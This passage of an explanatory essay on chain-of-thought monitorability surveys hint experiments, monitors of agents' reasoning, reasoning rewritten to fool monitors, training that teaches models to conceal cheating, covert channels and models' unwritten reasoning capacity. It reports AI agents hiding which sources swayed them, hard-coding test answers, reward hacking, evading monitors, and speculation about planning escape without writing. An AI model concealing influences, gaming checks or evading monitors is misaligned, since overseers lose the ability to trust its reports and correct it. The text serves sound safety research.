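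The same rates give a minimum for undisclosed influence. If the remark never pushes the agent towards A, then 40 runs in 100 would have gone to B anyway, and another 40 go to B only because of the remark. Only 20 runs in 100 name the remark, so at least 20 of those 40 were influenced by it without disclosing it. If the remark does sometimes push the agent towards A, it must push more than 40 runs towards B to produce the same totals, so the minimum of 20 still holds.

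Bürger and colleagues use the same reasoning to score models. They divide the effect by the rate with the source present (here 40/80) to get the *excess fraction*, the smallest share of these answers that the source must have influenced. They then divide the share of answers that disclose the influence (here 20/80) by the excess fraction. The supplier agent scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A score below 1 is a failure, because the agent discloses the influence less often than it must have occurred.

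The true amount of hidden influence may be well above the minimum. Some of the 20 disclosures may come from runs that would have ended in B anyway, and the remark can contribute to a choice without being decisive. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that relies on a laboratory value in every diagnosis but would still be right half the time without it, based on other evidence. The excess fraction is then only 50%, although the value influenced every answer.

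The auditor also can't tell which runs the remark affected. Sixty orders for B don't mention the remark, and it influenced at least a third of them, but the two rates don't show which ones. Repeating a run with the same random seed doesn't help much because, as Bürger and colleagues point out, inserting a sentence slightly changes the odds of many later words. Runs with and without it can therefore diverge and end in different answers, even if the model treats the sentence as irrelevant.

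Real data also has sampling error. At 100 runs per version, the minimum of 20 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 either way. Bürger and colleagues generated two separate batches of up to 1,000 reasoning texts for each version of a prompt, which is much more reliable but also expensive. Their experiments took roughly 5,000 GPU hours on models of at most 31 billion parameters.

A swap test would split the 40 points between the two paths. Suppose it gave these results, as orders for B out of 100:

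| Where the reasoning text comes from | Remark absent when the model orders | Remark present when the model orders |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without the remark | 40 | 46 |
| Runs with the remark | 72 | 80 |

Across each row, the remark adds 6 points of influence that bypasses the reasoning text when the reasoning comes from runs without the remark, and 8 points when it comes from runs with it. Down each column, changing the reasoning text adds 32 points when the remark is absent and 34 when it is present. The two effects measured from the same starting point, 6 and 32, add up to 38, not the full 40, because the remark has slightly more effect on an agent whose reasoning already leans towards B. Pearl shows that the total is the sum of one effect measured from the starting point and the other measured from the end point, which gives 6 + 34 or 32 + 8. Auditors who report a single figure for influence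 that bypasses the text should say which reasoning they held fixed.

Most of the influence in this example goes through the text, where a monitor could in principle find it. But in at least 20 out of 100 runs, the text doesn't mention the remark.

### Hidden influence and improper influence

An influence is hidden if the reasoning text does not disclose it, but whether it is improper depends on what the user or the company wanted. If an agent writes that it is sending money because a website instructed it to, the influence is disclosed but almost certainly improper. If the agent relies on a delivery date from a supplier's quotation without saying where the date came from, the influence is proper even though it is undisclosed.

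*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines noninterference for agents only in terms of propriety, meaning whether an influence is permitted. A policy lists the outputs that count as violations, such as calling a forbidden tool, and the information the agent may take from untrusted content. The agent passes if replacing harmless content with hostile content that offers the same permitted information changes the probability of a violation by no more than a small tolerance. An agent therefore fails even if it openly explains why it is obeying a malicious page, and passes even if it conceals a permitted influence.

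A policy may also allow a source to influence an outcome through one path but not through another. Pearl illustrates this with discrimination in hiring, quoting a court that asked whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The question covers only the direct effect of race or sex on the decision, not any effect that runs through the applicant's qualifications.

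The rule that excuses influence passing through an applicant's qualifications should not extend to reasoning text. Qualifications are facts about the applicant, but the reasoning is the decision-maker's own account and may itself be biased. Macar and colleagues had a model assess the same résumé under names that suggested different ethnicities and sexes. The names changed how often the model made certain points in its reasoning, and those changes helped explain the bias in its decisions, which was still discrimination even though the influence passed through the text.

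So for each source and sink, a policy must specify whether the source may influence the sink and whether any such influence must be stated in the reasoning. The company in the supplier example might decide as follows.

| Source | Sink | May it influence the sink? | Must the reasoning name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suppliers' quotations | Choice of supplier | Yes | No |
| General remarks on retrieved pages | Choice of supplier | Yes | Yes |
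| Any retrieved page | Account number for the payment | No | Naming it is no excuse |

The permissions in this table serve the same function as declassification and endorsement in classical systems, which also change what the system permits. Disclosure changes only what an overseer can find out. If a developer treated a mention in the reasoning as an endorsement, an agent would be allowed to follow any instructions on a web page as long as it mentioned them in its reasoning first.

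Programmers write a declassification into the program or the policy, where others can review it before anything runs. But an agent that decides mid-task that a remark is fair evidence about a supplier has granted itself an exception, and the company may want to know even when the reasoning sounds convincing.

### Can a model disclose every influence?

Reasoning cannot disclose every influence on an answer, because every word of the prompt affects the model's computation, as do the order of the quotations and the tone of the instruction. Bürger and colleagues note that stating all of these influences would amount to transcribing the entire computation. They require only that the reasoning name the "key" factors, and they concede that "key" is vague. They have to assume that a factor with a substantial effect on the answer is a key one, although it might only have decided many cases in which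 the model was close to undecided.

A specification, like a taint tracker, can be limited to a few chosen sources and sinks. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with NeuroTaint, a tool that audits AI agents' logs. A policy file lists which of an agent's tools count as sources, such as web search and email, and which count as sinks, such as sending a message or running code. When NeuroTaint finds a flow from a source to a sink, the user decides whether it is harmful. A developer can limit a disclosure rule in the same way, and also set a minimum effect size. Bürger and colleagues, for instance, leave out effects of 8 percentage points or less.

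Limiting the rule keeps the number of required disclosures manageable, but someone still has to choose the sources well. The company could not have listed the remark about other firms in advance. It could have listed "anything on a retrieved page", but removing a whole page also removes facts that the agent should use. The measured effect also depends on what, if anything, replaces the source. Bürger and colleagues delete the sentence, while Cai and colleagues substitute neutral content. Replacing the remark with a claim that most firms choose A would probably produce a larger effect than either. A complete specification therefore has to state the comparison as well as the source and the sink.

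A limited rule also allows too much disclosure. An agent that named every listed source as a reason for every action would never fail to disclose an influence, but the monitor would learn nothing from its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that their method would give such a model a perfect score. They could not add a penalty for false disclosures, because their experiments show how often a detail must have mattered but never establish that it did not affect a given answer.

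## How much hidden influence can a monitor read from the reasoning text?

The supplier example used invented rates. Researchers have measured real ones since 2023, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions, where they can easily insert a sentence that favours one option and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Hint experiments

A hint experiment compares two runs, as noninterference requires. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark from the user that the answer is probably C. The researcher keeps the cases where the answer switches to C and counts how often the reasoning text mentions that the hint was used.

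Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that cues such as a suggested answer influenced models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. The models they tested predated today's reasoning models.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, ran the experiment on two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six kinds of hint, some innocuous, such as the user's opinion or the model's own earlier answer, and some improper, such as leaked grading code or an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1.

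Anthropic reports that the reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on the tasks raised disclosure at first, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, it levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at 20% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring and disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

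Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, some of them from early 2026. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did. The models disclosed their own earlier answers least often (35.5%), followed by the user's opinion (53.9%). These two hints most resemble the supplier remark because nothing about them looks improper.

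Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a model that already has a correct answer can often find good independent grounds for it, and then fills its reasoning with those grounds.

Small differences between these rates mean little. Young found in earlier work that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Counting switches is also an imperfect way to find influence. Suppose adding any sentence changes 6% of answers, and these changes are spread evenly over the three other options. Then 2% of answers would switch to the hinted option by chance. If 20% switch to it in total, one in ten of those switches is unrelated to the hint. The count also misses cases where the hint strengthened an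 answer the model would have given anyway.

### Instructions and passing remarks

*Monitoring Monitorability* calls tests like these intervention evaluations, in which a monitor must tell from the reasoning whether a deliberate change to the input affected the model's behaviour. The paper also tests whether the reasoning contains the steps needed for a solution, and whether a monitor can recognise properties of the output such as cheating. The score is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag, so a perfect monitor scores 1. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the paper's overall results at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

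Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave seven reasoning models the same nudge in two forms. In one, the user told the model to act on the nudge and hide that it had done so. In the other, the nudge was a passing detail. They also tried adding a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that told the model to stay focused on relevant matters. The table shows the share of behaviour changes that the monitor traced to the nudge.

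| Task | Instruction to follow and conceal | Passing detail | Passing detail, with a prompt to stay focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions, where the answers to the worked examples follow a positional pattern | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | not tested |
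| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The instructed models were easier to catch because they tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning, and a passing detail contains no instruction to repeat. On everyday choices, the task closest to the supplier example, the monitor missed about five out of six influenced choices, even though it was told exactly which nudge to look for. The four tasks with passing details scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 on the measure used in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

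The 5% in the first row comes from a prompt that told the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The prompt barely reduced how often the nudge changed the choice, but it made the influence much harder to see. The company in the supplier example gave its agent almost the same instruction when it asked for a decision based on price and delivery time.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

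A high detection rate doesn't prove that the monitor learned anything from the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models hints that cited an authority. Their monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones on a small, balanced set of cases. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test provides no evidence that reading the reasoning helped.

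*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found a similar problem with agents that cheat on programming tasks. It used 1,095 recorded runs in which an agent passed an automatic check without doing the intended work. In about 77% of them, the agent's commands revealed the cheating. In the other 23%, a monitor caught the cheating only if it could also read the reasoning.

Shiromani and Richter then had another model rewrite the reasoning to sound like good-faith engineering, without changing any command or output. On a random sample of cheating runs, the monitor's catch rate fell from 98% to 73%. On runs where the catch depended on the reasoning, it fell from 96% to 4%. An ordinary paraphrase of the reasoning lowered the rate only from 91% to 85%.

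The rewritten reasoning was accurate about what the agent had done and misleading only about why, so monitors that checked it against the commands found no contradictions. Even a monitor that had seen two examples of the trick caught only 20% of the rewritten cases. Another was told to distrust the reasoning and judge only whether the commands accomplished the task, yet its average suspicion score fell from 0.84 to 0.14 when the reasoning changed. That monitor itself violated noninterference, because text it was supposed to disregard changed its verdict.

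Agents don't yet seem to conceal this much on their own. Shiromani and Richter told three models to cheat on 27 tasks and to narrate their work as if it were innocent. A monitor calibrated on each model's honest work caught all 127 resulting cheats, and still caught 124 after the researchers applied their rewrite. The fall to 4% is therefore evidence about how much a monitor can depend on text that the agent controls, but only weak evidence about how often agents now evade monitors.

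### A limit on what reading can add

Anwar and colleagues worked out how much a monitor can gain from the reasoning text in principle. As before, X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Let Y be the attribute that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The gain δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

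0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

Suppose an agent cheats in half of its runs on some prompt. A monitor that reads only the prompt has to guess and is right 50% of the time. If a telltale phrase appears in 80% of the cheating runs and 20% of the honest ones, a monitor that looks for it is right 80% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points. The phrase carries about 0.19 nats of information about cheating, so the formula limits the gain to at most 62 points. The limit is more useful when the reasoning carries very little information. At 0.005 nats, no monitor could gain more than 10 points.

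Any gain requires information about the output, but that information may concern the wrong part of it. For an attribute that depends only on the prompt and the output, Anwar and colleagues split the information into two terms:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first term is information about the attribute, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Suppose a supplier agent sends half its orders to A and half to B, and independently uses a wrong account number for half its payments. Its reasoning always names the supplier but never mentions the account. The reasoning carries one bit of information about the output, all of it in the second term. Reading it doesn't help a monitor detect wrong account numbers, so the monitor is still right only half the time.

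Even information about the right attribute may not improve accuracy if the attribute is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and that a suspicious phrase appears in 100 runs, 40 of which involve cheating. Most runs with the phrase are still honest, so a monitor is most accurate if it calls every run honest. It is then right 900 times, whether or not it reads the reasoning. But a reviewer who inspected only the 100 runs with the phrase would find 40 of the 100 cheats. For rare attacks, catch rates and false alarms are better measures of the reasoning's value than accuracy is.

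### Misreading the model and misjudging the behaviour

A real monitor falls short of the ideal one for two reasons. It may predict the agent's output wrongly from the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. Or it may predict the output correctly and misjudge whether that output has the attribute, which they call *elicitation error*. They measure both by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far one set of probabilities is from another, and prove that

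loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error)).

For a case of the information gap, suppose that whenever an agent writes "handle the known inputs first", it goes on to hard-code the test answers 60% of the time. The monitor takes the phrase for ordinary caution and expects hard-coding only 40% of the time. The ideal monitor would predict cheating and be right in 60% of these runs, while the real one predicts honest work and is right in 40%. The information gap is

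0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08 nats,

which allows a loss of up to 40 points. The actual loss is 20.

As an example of elicitation error, suppose instead that the monitor correctly predicts exactly which program the agent will write. Expert reviewers would call such a program cheating 60% of the time, but the monitor estimates the chance at 40%, so it again loses 20 points.

A developer can shrink the information gap by using a monitor that predicts this agent better. If the monitor is the agent's own model, the gap is zero by construction. To reduce elicitation error, the developer can use a more capable monitor, more computation or a clearer definition of the attribute. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are not very good at hiding information in innocent-looking text.

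Li and colleagues found that a jury of three OpenAI models often misjudged security analyses written by a DeepSeek model. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but its verdict matched the human label in only 42% of 59 cases. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, all three models accepted a claim that null characters embedded in a string could make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the first null character. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels much more often than the jury did, so the material was not the main cause of the jury's errors.

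### Rewarding informative reasoning

Because the possible gain depends on what the model writes, a developer could try to increase that gain by training the model. Anwar and colleagues tested this on small Qwen models with three tasks that each contained a loophole. In a programming task, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In a mathematics task, any negative number earned full marks. In a task that involved translating theorems into the formal language Lean, a trivial statement that compiled earned the reward.

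In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning stopped matching the answers even though nobody had trained the models against the monitor. The models wrote what looked like genuine work and then used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor increased concealment on all three tasks. In the programming task, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

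A judge model scored the final reasoning texts from 0 to 4 on *legibility*, how easily a person can follow them, and *coverage*, how completely they explain the answer. After training on the programming task with only the task reward, the texts scored 4.00 for legibility but only 0.81 for coverage, because they left out most of what a reader would need to arrive at the answer.

Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 reasoning texts, each followed by an output. A text z with output o earns

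log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, z′) over all 16 texts z′),

divided by the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other texts.

With this reward added, coverage on the programming task rose to 2.60 and the model gradually stopped cheating. Cheating never became established in the mathematics task, and in the Lean task it declined but did not disappear. A model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the grader favoured predictable answers, the share of texts that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But the judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of texts.

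*Monitorability Is Trainable* used a similar reward in a separate training stage, with no task reward, and concentrated it on the least informative texts. It also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, to discourage it from inventing a private code. The paper started with two models that had already learned to conceal, one that cheated on programming tests and one that denied product defects to customers. The last column of the table below is the rate of bad behaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

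| Behaviour | Stage | How often it occurred | Share the monitor caught | Missed, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | about 85 |
| Cheating on programming tests | After | 26.6% | 37.4% | about 17 |
| Denying a product defect | Before | 55.6% | 39.5% | about 34 |
| Denying a product defect | After | 24.5% | 93.1% | about 2 |

In the programming experiment, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement either, since a model trained only to write more had a catch rate of just 3.9%.

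The paper describes two ways such training can help. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. In *replacement*, both its reasoning and its behavior change. Most of the improvement in the programming experiment came from replacement. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the number it missed would have fallen from about 85 to 26 per 100 runs. For the denied defects, the same calculation gives a fall from about 34 to 15, and the better catch rate accounts for the rest of the improvement.

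### Does the reward disclose sources or only predict outputs?

The reward compares reasoning texts written for the same prompt. In the supplier example, all 16 texts would come from runs with the remark on the page. "B is cheaper, so order B" makes the order just as predictable as "most firms choose B, so order B", so both would earn about the same reward, and the formula gives no extra reward for mentioning the remark.

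Now suppose the agent always orders B when the remark is present, but would have ordered B without it in half of those runs. The output never varies, so the reasoning can't carry any information about it. A monitor could still use the reasoning to tell which orders the remark caused. Reasoning can therefore help a monitor audit the source even when it doesn't help predict the action, and the reverse is also possible.

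The results so far are mostly about outputs. After the training in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the reasoning more often described the strategy that the program really used. The paper's closest test to a hint experiment used ethical questions with a cue favouring answer B. The model chose B about as often after training as before. The share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, though the margins of error overlap. More of the texts may therefore have affected the answer, but this doesn't show that they named the cue.

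Training could still help indirectly by moving influence that bypasses the reasoning text into the text, where a monitor might notice its effects. A developer who wants the model to name the source of the influence would probably have to reward that directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) comes closer to this by training on paired runs with and without an intervention. It compares three methods, one of which rewards the model according to a monitor's verdicts, and finds that monitorability generally improves under all three.

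*Learning to Be Monitored* bases its scores on *causal recall*, the share of truly influenced runs that the monitor flags. Nobody can observe this directly, so the paper derives an upper and a lower bound. In the supplier example, the remark decided 40 of the 80 orders for B, assuming it never pushed the agent towards A, and 20 of those 80 runs named it. A monitor that flagged those 20 runs would have a causal recall of 50% if the remark had decided all of them, and zero if it had decided none. The paper reports that its two scores, one for each bound, can lead to different conclusions on individual tasks.

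### Easy hints and necessary reasoning

On one reading of this evidence, models often leave what influenced them out of their reasoning, and a monitor should not rely on that reasoning. The hint experiments support this reading, as do the cases where passing remarks changed everyday choices.

Others are more optimistic, in line with Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity. A reader commenting on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that using obvious hints takes almost no reasoning, so the experiments are weak evidence about behaviour that needs a lot. Chen and colleagues accept part of this and limit their doubts about catching rare, catastrophic behaviour to settings like theirs, where the task doesn't require written reasoning.

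Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested the optimistic reading. They replaced a remark such as "Airline A's parent company has wage-theft violations" with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so the model had to connect an airline to its operator, the operator to a contractor and the contractor to a fine. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini only from 31% to 33%. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, in which undisclosed influence disappeared when acting on it required several steps of arithmetic.

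Some findings seem to point the other way. Anthropic reports lower disclosure on harder questions, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks. But a question can be hard while the hint is easy to follow, as with Duzan and Cooper Stickland's exam questions. Written reasoning substantially improved the models' answers, yet for six of the seven models the monitor detected only 5% of the switches caused by the positional pattern. Monitorability seems to depend on whether the model needs written steps to act on the source, and task difficulty is a poor guide to that.

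Models also differ in how much they need written steps. Most of the models that Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested needed written reasoning to follow a chain of six facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only for much longer chains, so the experiment gave them chains of 15. This fits the broader decline in monitorability that the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. An influence that one model has to write out may therefore not appear in its successor's reasoning text.

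## Is influence that bypasses the text like a covert channel?

If a model can act on a source without writing anything down, the source can influence the action through a path that the monitor does not read. Security engineers have dealt with unwatched paths since the 1970s. They found that a computer system can block every path meant for communication and still leak data through something else, such as how busy the machine is. They call such a path a *covert channel*. Their methods are useful for asking how much the unwatched path in a language model can carry, but their remedies mostly don't apply.

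### Lampson's problem and the Orange Book

Butler Lampson introduced the term in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The problem resembles that of the tax program. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass any of the data to its owner. Lampson divided the paths the program might use into three groups:

- *Storage*: the program writes the data somewhere that its owner can later read, such as a file.
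- *Legitimate channels*: the program has to send its owner a bill, and the bill might contain more than the price.
- *Covert channels*: these are paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the load of the system, which other programs on the same machine can notice.

Other programs also affect the load, so this kind of channel is noisy. Lampson pointed out that noise does not remove the danger, because information theory shows how to send data reliably through a noisy channel at a lower rate.

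The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, divides covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a covert storage channel, one program changes something the system keeps, such as the amount of free disk space, and another program observes the change. (The name is confusing because Lampson had treated storage and covert channels as separate groups.) In a covert timing channel, one program changes how long an operation takes for another. A system's makers had to search for storage channels to earn the B2 rating, and for timing channels as well to earn the stricter B3 rating.

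The analysis starts with a list of every resource that one program can alter and another can observe. The analyst then estimates how many bits per second each one could carry. Suppose two programs share a setting that is either on or off, and one of them can change it 50 times a second. The channel carries at most 50 bits per second. If other activity makes the second program misread the setting 11% of the time, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives

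50 × (1 − H(0.11)) ≈ 25 bits per second,

where H is the same measure of uncertainty as in the supplier calculation. The designers can close the channel by giving each program its own copy of the setting. They can also narrow it by limiting how often the setting may change, or leave it open and log its use.

The Orange Book described covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also called for systems to be able to audit any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. A low rate is reassuring only when the secret is large. At one bit per second, a program would need about three months to leak a megabyte, but only about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

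### How information moves between words in a transformer

A Transformer revises the numerical state of each token layer by layer. In every layer, an operation called *attention* lets each token's position read from the states that earlier positions had when they entered that layer. The software caches what later positions will need to avoid recomputing it. After the last layer, the model turns the newest state into a probability for each possible next token, samples a token, and feeds it into the first layer at the next position.

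An early position can therefore affect later ones in two ways. It can influence which word the model samples, which later positions then take as input, or it can influence them directly through the cached states. A monitor of the reasoning text has access only to the words. In the supplier example, the states computed from the remark are still in the cache when the model writes the order, so the remark can influence the order without passing through the reasoning text.

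The two paths differ greatly in size. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and usually far less, because the preceding text makes most tokens very unlikely. If the state at one layer consists of 5,376 sixteen-bit numbers, it stores 5,376 × 16 = 86,016 raw bits, over 5,000 times as many as the token carries. A model has dozens of such layers.

The larger figure is an upper limit on storage and a poor guide to how much the model can use. Many slightly different states lead to the same next word. Attention also blends the states of many positions, and a later layer can extract only the patterns it learned to extract in training. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't mean that 5,000 times as much reasoning happens inside the model as in its text.

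These bits should also be interpreted carefully because the prompt, the written words and the model's parameters completely determine the cached states, apart from small rounding differences. Anyone with all three could recalculate the cache, so in the strict information-theoretic sense it adds no information to what they have. But a monitor that reads only the words has not done the computation that produced the cache, or learned to interpret the results.

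### Why long reasoning still tends to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity relies on the fact that only a written token can bring a result from a late layer back to an early one. Attention lets layer 20 use what layer 19 produced at any earlier position, but not what layer 21 produced. In a network with 60 layers, a chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than 60 layers without a written token, however many positions take part.

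Suppose each step of a calculation takes ten layers and needs the result of the step before. The model can do six steps before it has to produce a token. A calculation with 30 such steps needs at least five passes through the network, so the model has to produce at least four tokens before it can finish. This limits the number of steps that depend on each other, not the total amount of work, since a model can do many operations in parallel within each layer.

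An experiment in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) illustrates the difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). When the researchers lengthened the prompt with material unrelated to the problem, the score rose by up to 12 percentage points. The extra material gave the model no facts and could not lengthen the longest chain of steps. It gave the model more positions to compute in, and anything useful computed there had to reach the answer through the cached states. On graduate-level science questions the gain was at most about 4 points, and on one test of strategic reasoning the score fell.

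The argument from the depth limit also assumes that the model needs as many steps as a person would. Training may have taught it a shortcut, or it may be able to do several steps at once. So the argument suggests that long reasoning tends to appear in the text, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both cases, a monitor watches only one of several paths, and a clean record of that path is no evidence about the others. An auditor who read every bill from Lampson's service program would learn nothing about its effect on system load. Similarly, an auditor who reads every word of an agent's reasoning has not examined the cached states.

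Capacity also matters in both cases, meaning whether a path can carry enough to cause harm. Computers always share some resources between programs, and attention always lets a model's output depend directly on its input, so an auditor learns very little from the mere existence of another path.

But a covert channel connects two parties that a policy is supposed to keep apart. The customer does not want the service program to send its owner anything beyond the bill. Inside a language model, the positions that process the web page and the position that produces the order belong to one computation, and the user wants information to pass between them so that the agent can use the suppliers' prices. Attention is not covert in Lampson's sense, because designers built it to transfer information. If anything, the cache resembles Lampson's storage, while the reasoning text resembles the bill, a legitimate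 channel that may convey more than its reader notices.

This difference rules out the usual remedies. Engineers can close a covert channel and leave the rest of the system working, though often more slowly, but a model without attention could not relate one word to another. A developer can keep the remark out of the model's input, but then the agent can't use it even where the company would welcome it. Auditing is still possible, but it requires access to the internal states or repeated runs.

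Classical analysts also assumed that someone wanted to use the channel. They calculated the highest rate that a sender and receiver could achieve by agreeing on the best possible code, since a determined spy would look for that code. But a remark can sway a choice of supplier without anyone sending a coded message or trying to hide anything, so the maximum capacity of the internal path is a poor guide to how much influence normally passes through it.

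Bits per second are also a poor measure of harm when the concern is integrity. In the invented swap test, adding the remark raised orders for B from 40 to 46 in 100 while the reasoning text stayed the same. If the remark is present half the time, this influence amounts to only

H(0.43) − ½ H(0.40) − ½ H(0.46) ≈ 0.003 bits per order.

An Orange Book evaluator would have ignored a channel that small unless the orders came very quickly. But because of the remark, an extra 60 of every 1,000 orders go to B. Stealing a file requires moving the whole file, while influencing a decision between two options takes at most one bit, and a fraction of a bit is enough to change the odds.

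Limited capacity doesn't protect against small influences, because even a tiny direct path can carry them, but it may offer a good deal of protection against long hidden plans. The relevant capacity is how much problem-solving a model can do before it has to write something down. Researchers can measure this roughly by having the model solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What models can do without writing

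*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks and compared the results with earlier ones for GPT-5.5. The table shows the share of correct answers on some of these sets.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
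| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The lookup chains had up to ten links, each depending on the one before, so they test serial reasoning directly. Astra made no mistakes on them but failed most of the number puzzles. How much it can do without writing therefore depends heavily on the kind of task.

Researchers summarise such results by estimating a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same method gave 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers had earlier predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, so progress has been faster than they expected.

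However, their estimate for Astra depends on an assumption. The model got nearly everything right on ten sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gives 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets Astra had mastered instead gave 9 minutes. One reader objected that the assumed failures needed evidence. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, but they agreed that the lack of long tasks is a serious limitation. The horizon shrinks to about a minute and a half if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

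The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, without writing out steps Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that recognises a problem's type may need far fewer dependent steps than a student who takes 40 minutes to solve it.

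Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about what such a horizon means for monitoring. One argued that even four minutes of unwritten planning is enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to explore the possibility, and that a model could do this any number of times during a long task. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes would be too short to outwit good monitors or plan a large project, but found the trend extremely concerning.

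Because of the depth limit, a model that thinks briefly at each of a thousand positions can't join those thoughts into one long chain unless some of the results pass through its text or actions. But the limit offers little protection for a choice between two suppliers, which takes a buyer a few minutes at most and so probably fits within Astra's horizon.

A long horizon shows that a model could do without written reasoning, but not that it does so when it is free to write. The horizon therefore measures how much protection has been lost because the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning. The remaining protection depends on the model's habits.

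### What raises the capacity

In November 2026, OpenAI examined which parts of a model's development improve reasoning without written text. One is better prediction in the first phase of training, which developers measure by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation and asks all leading laboratories to publish the figures for their own models.

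Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general, and the internal path's capacity grows as a side effect. To limit that capacity by keeping perplexity higher, they would have to accept a model that is worse at predicting text.

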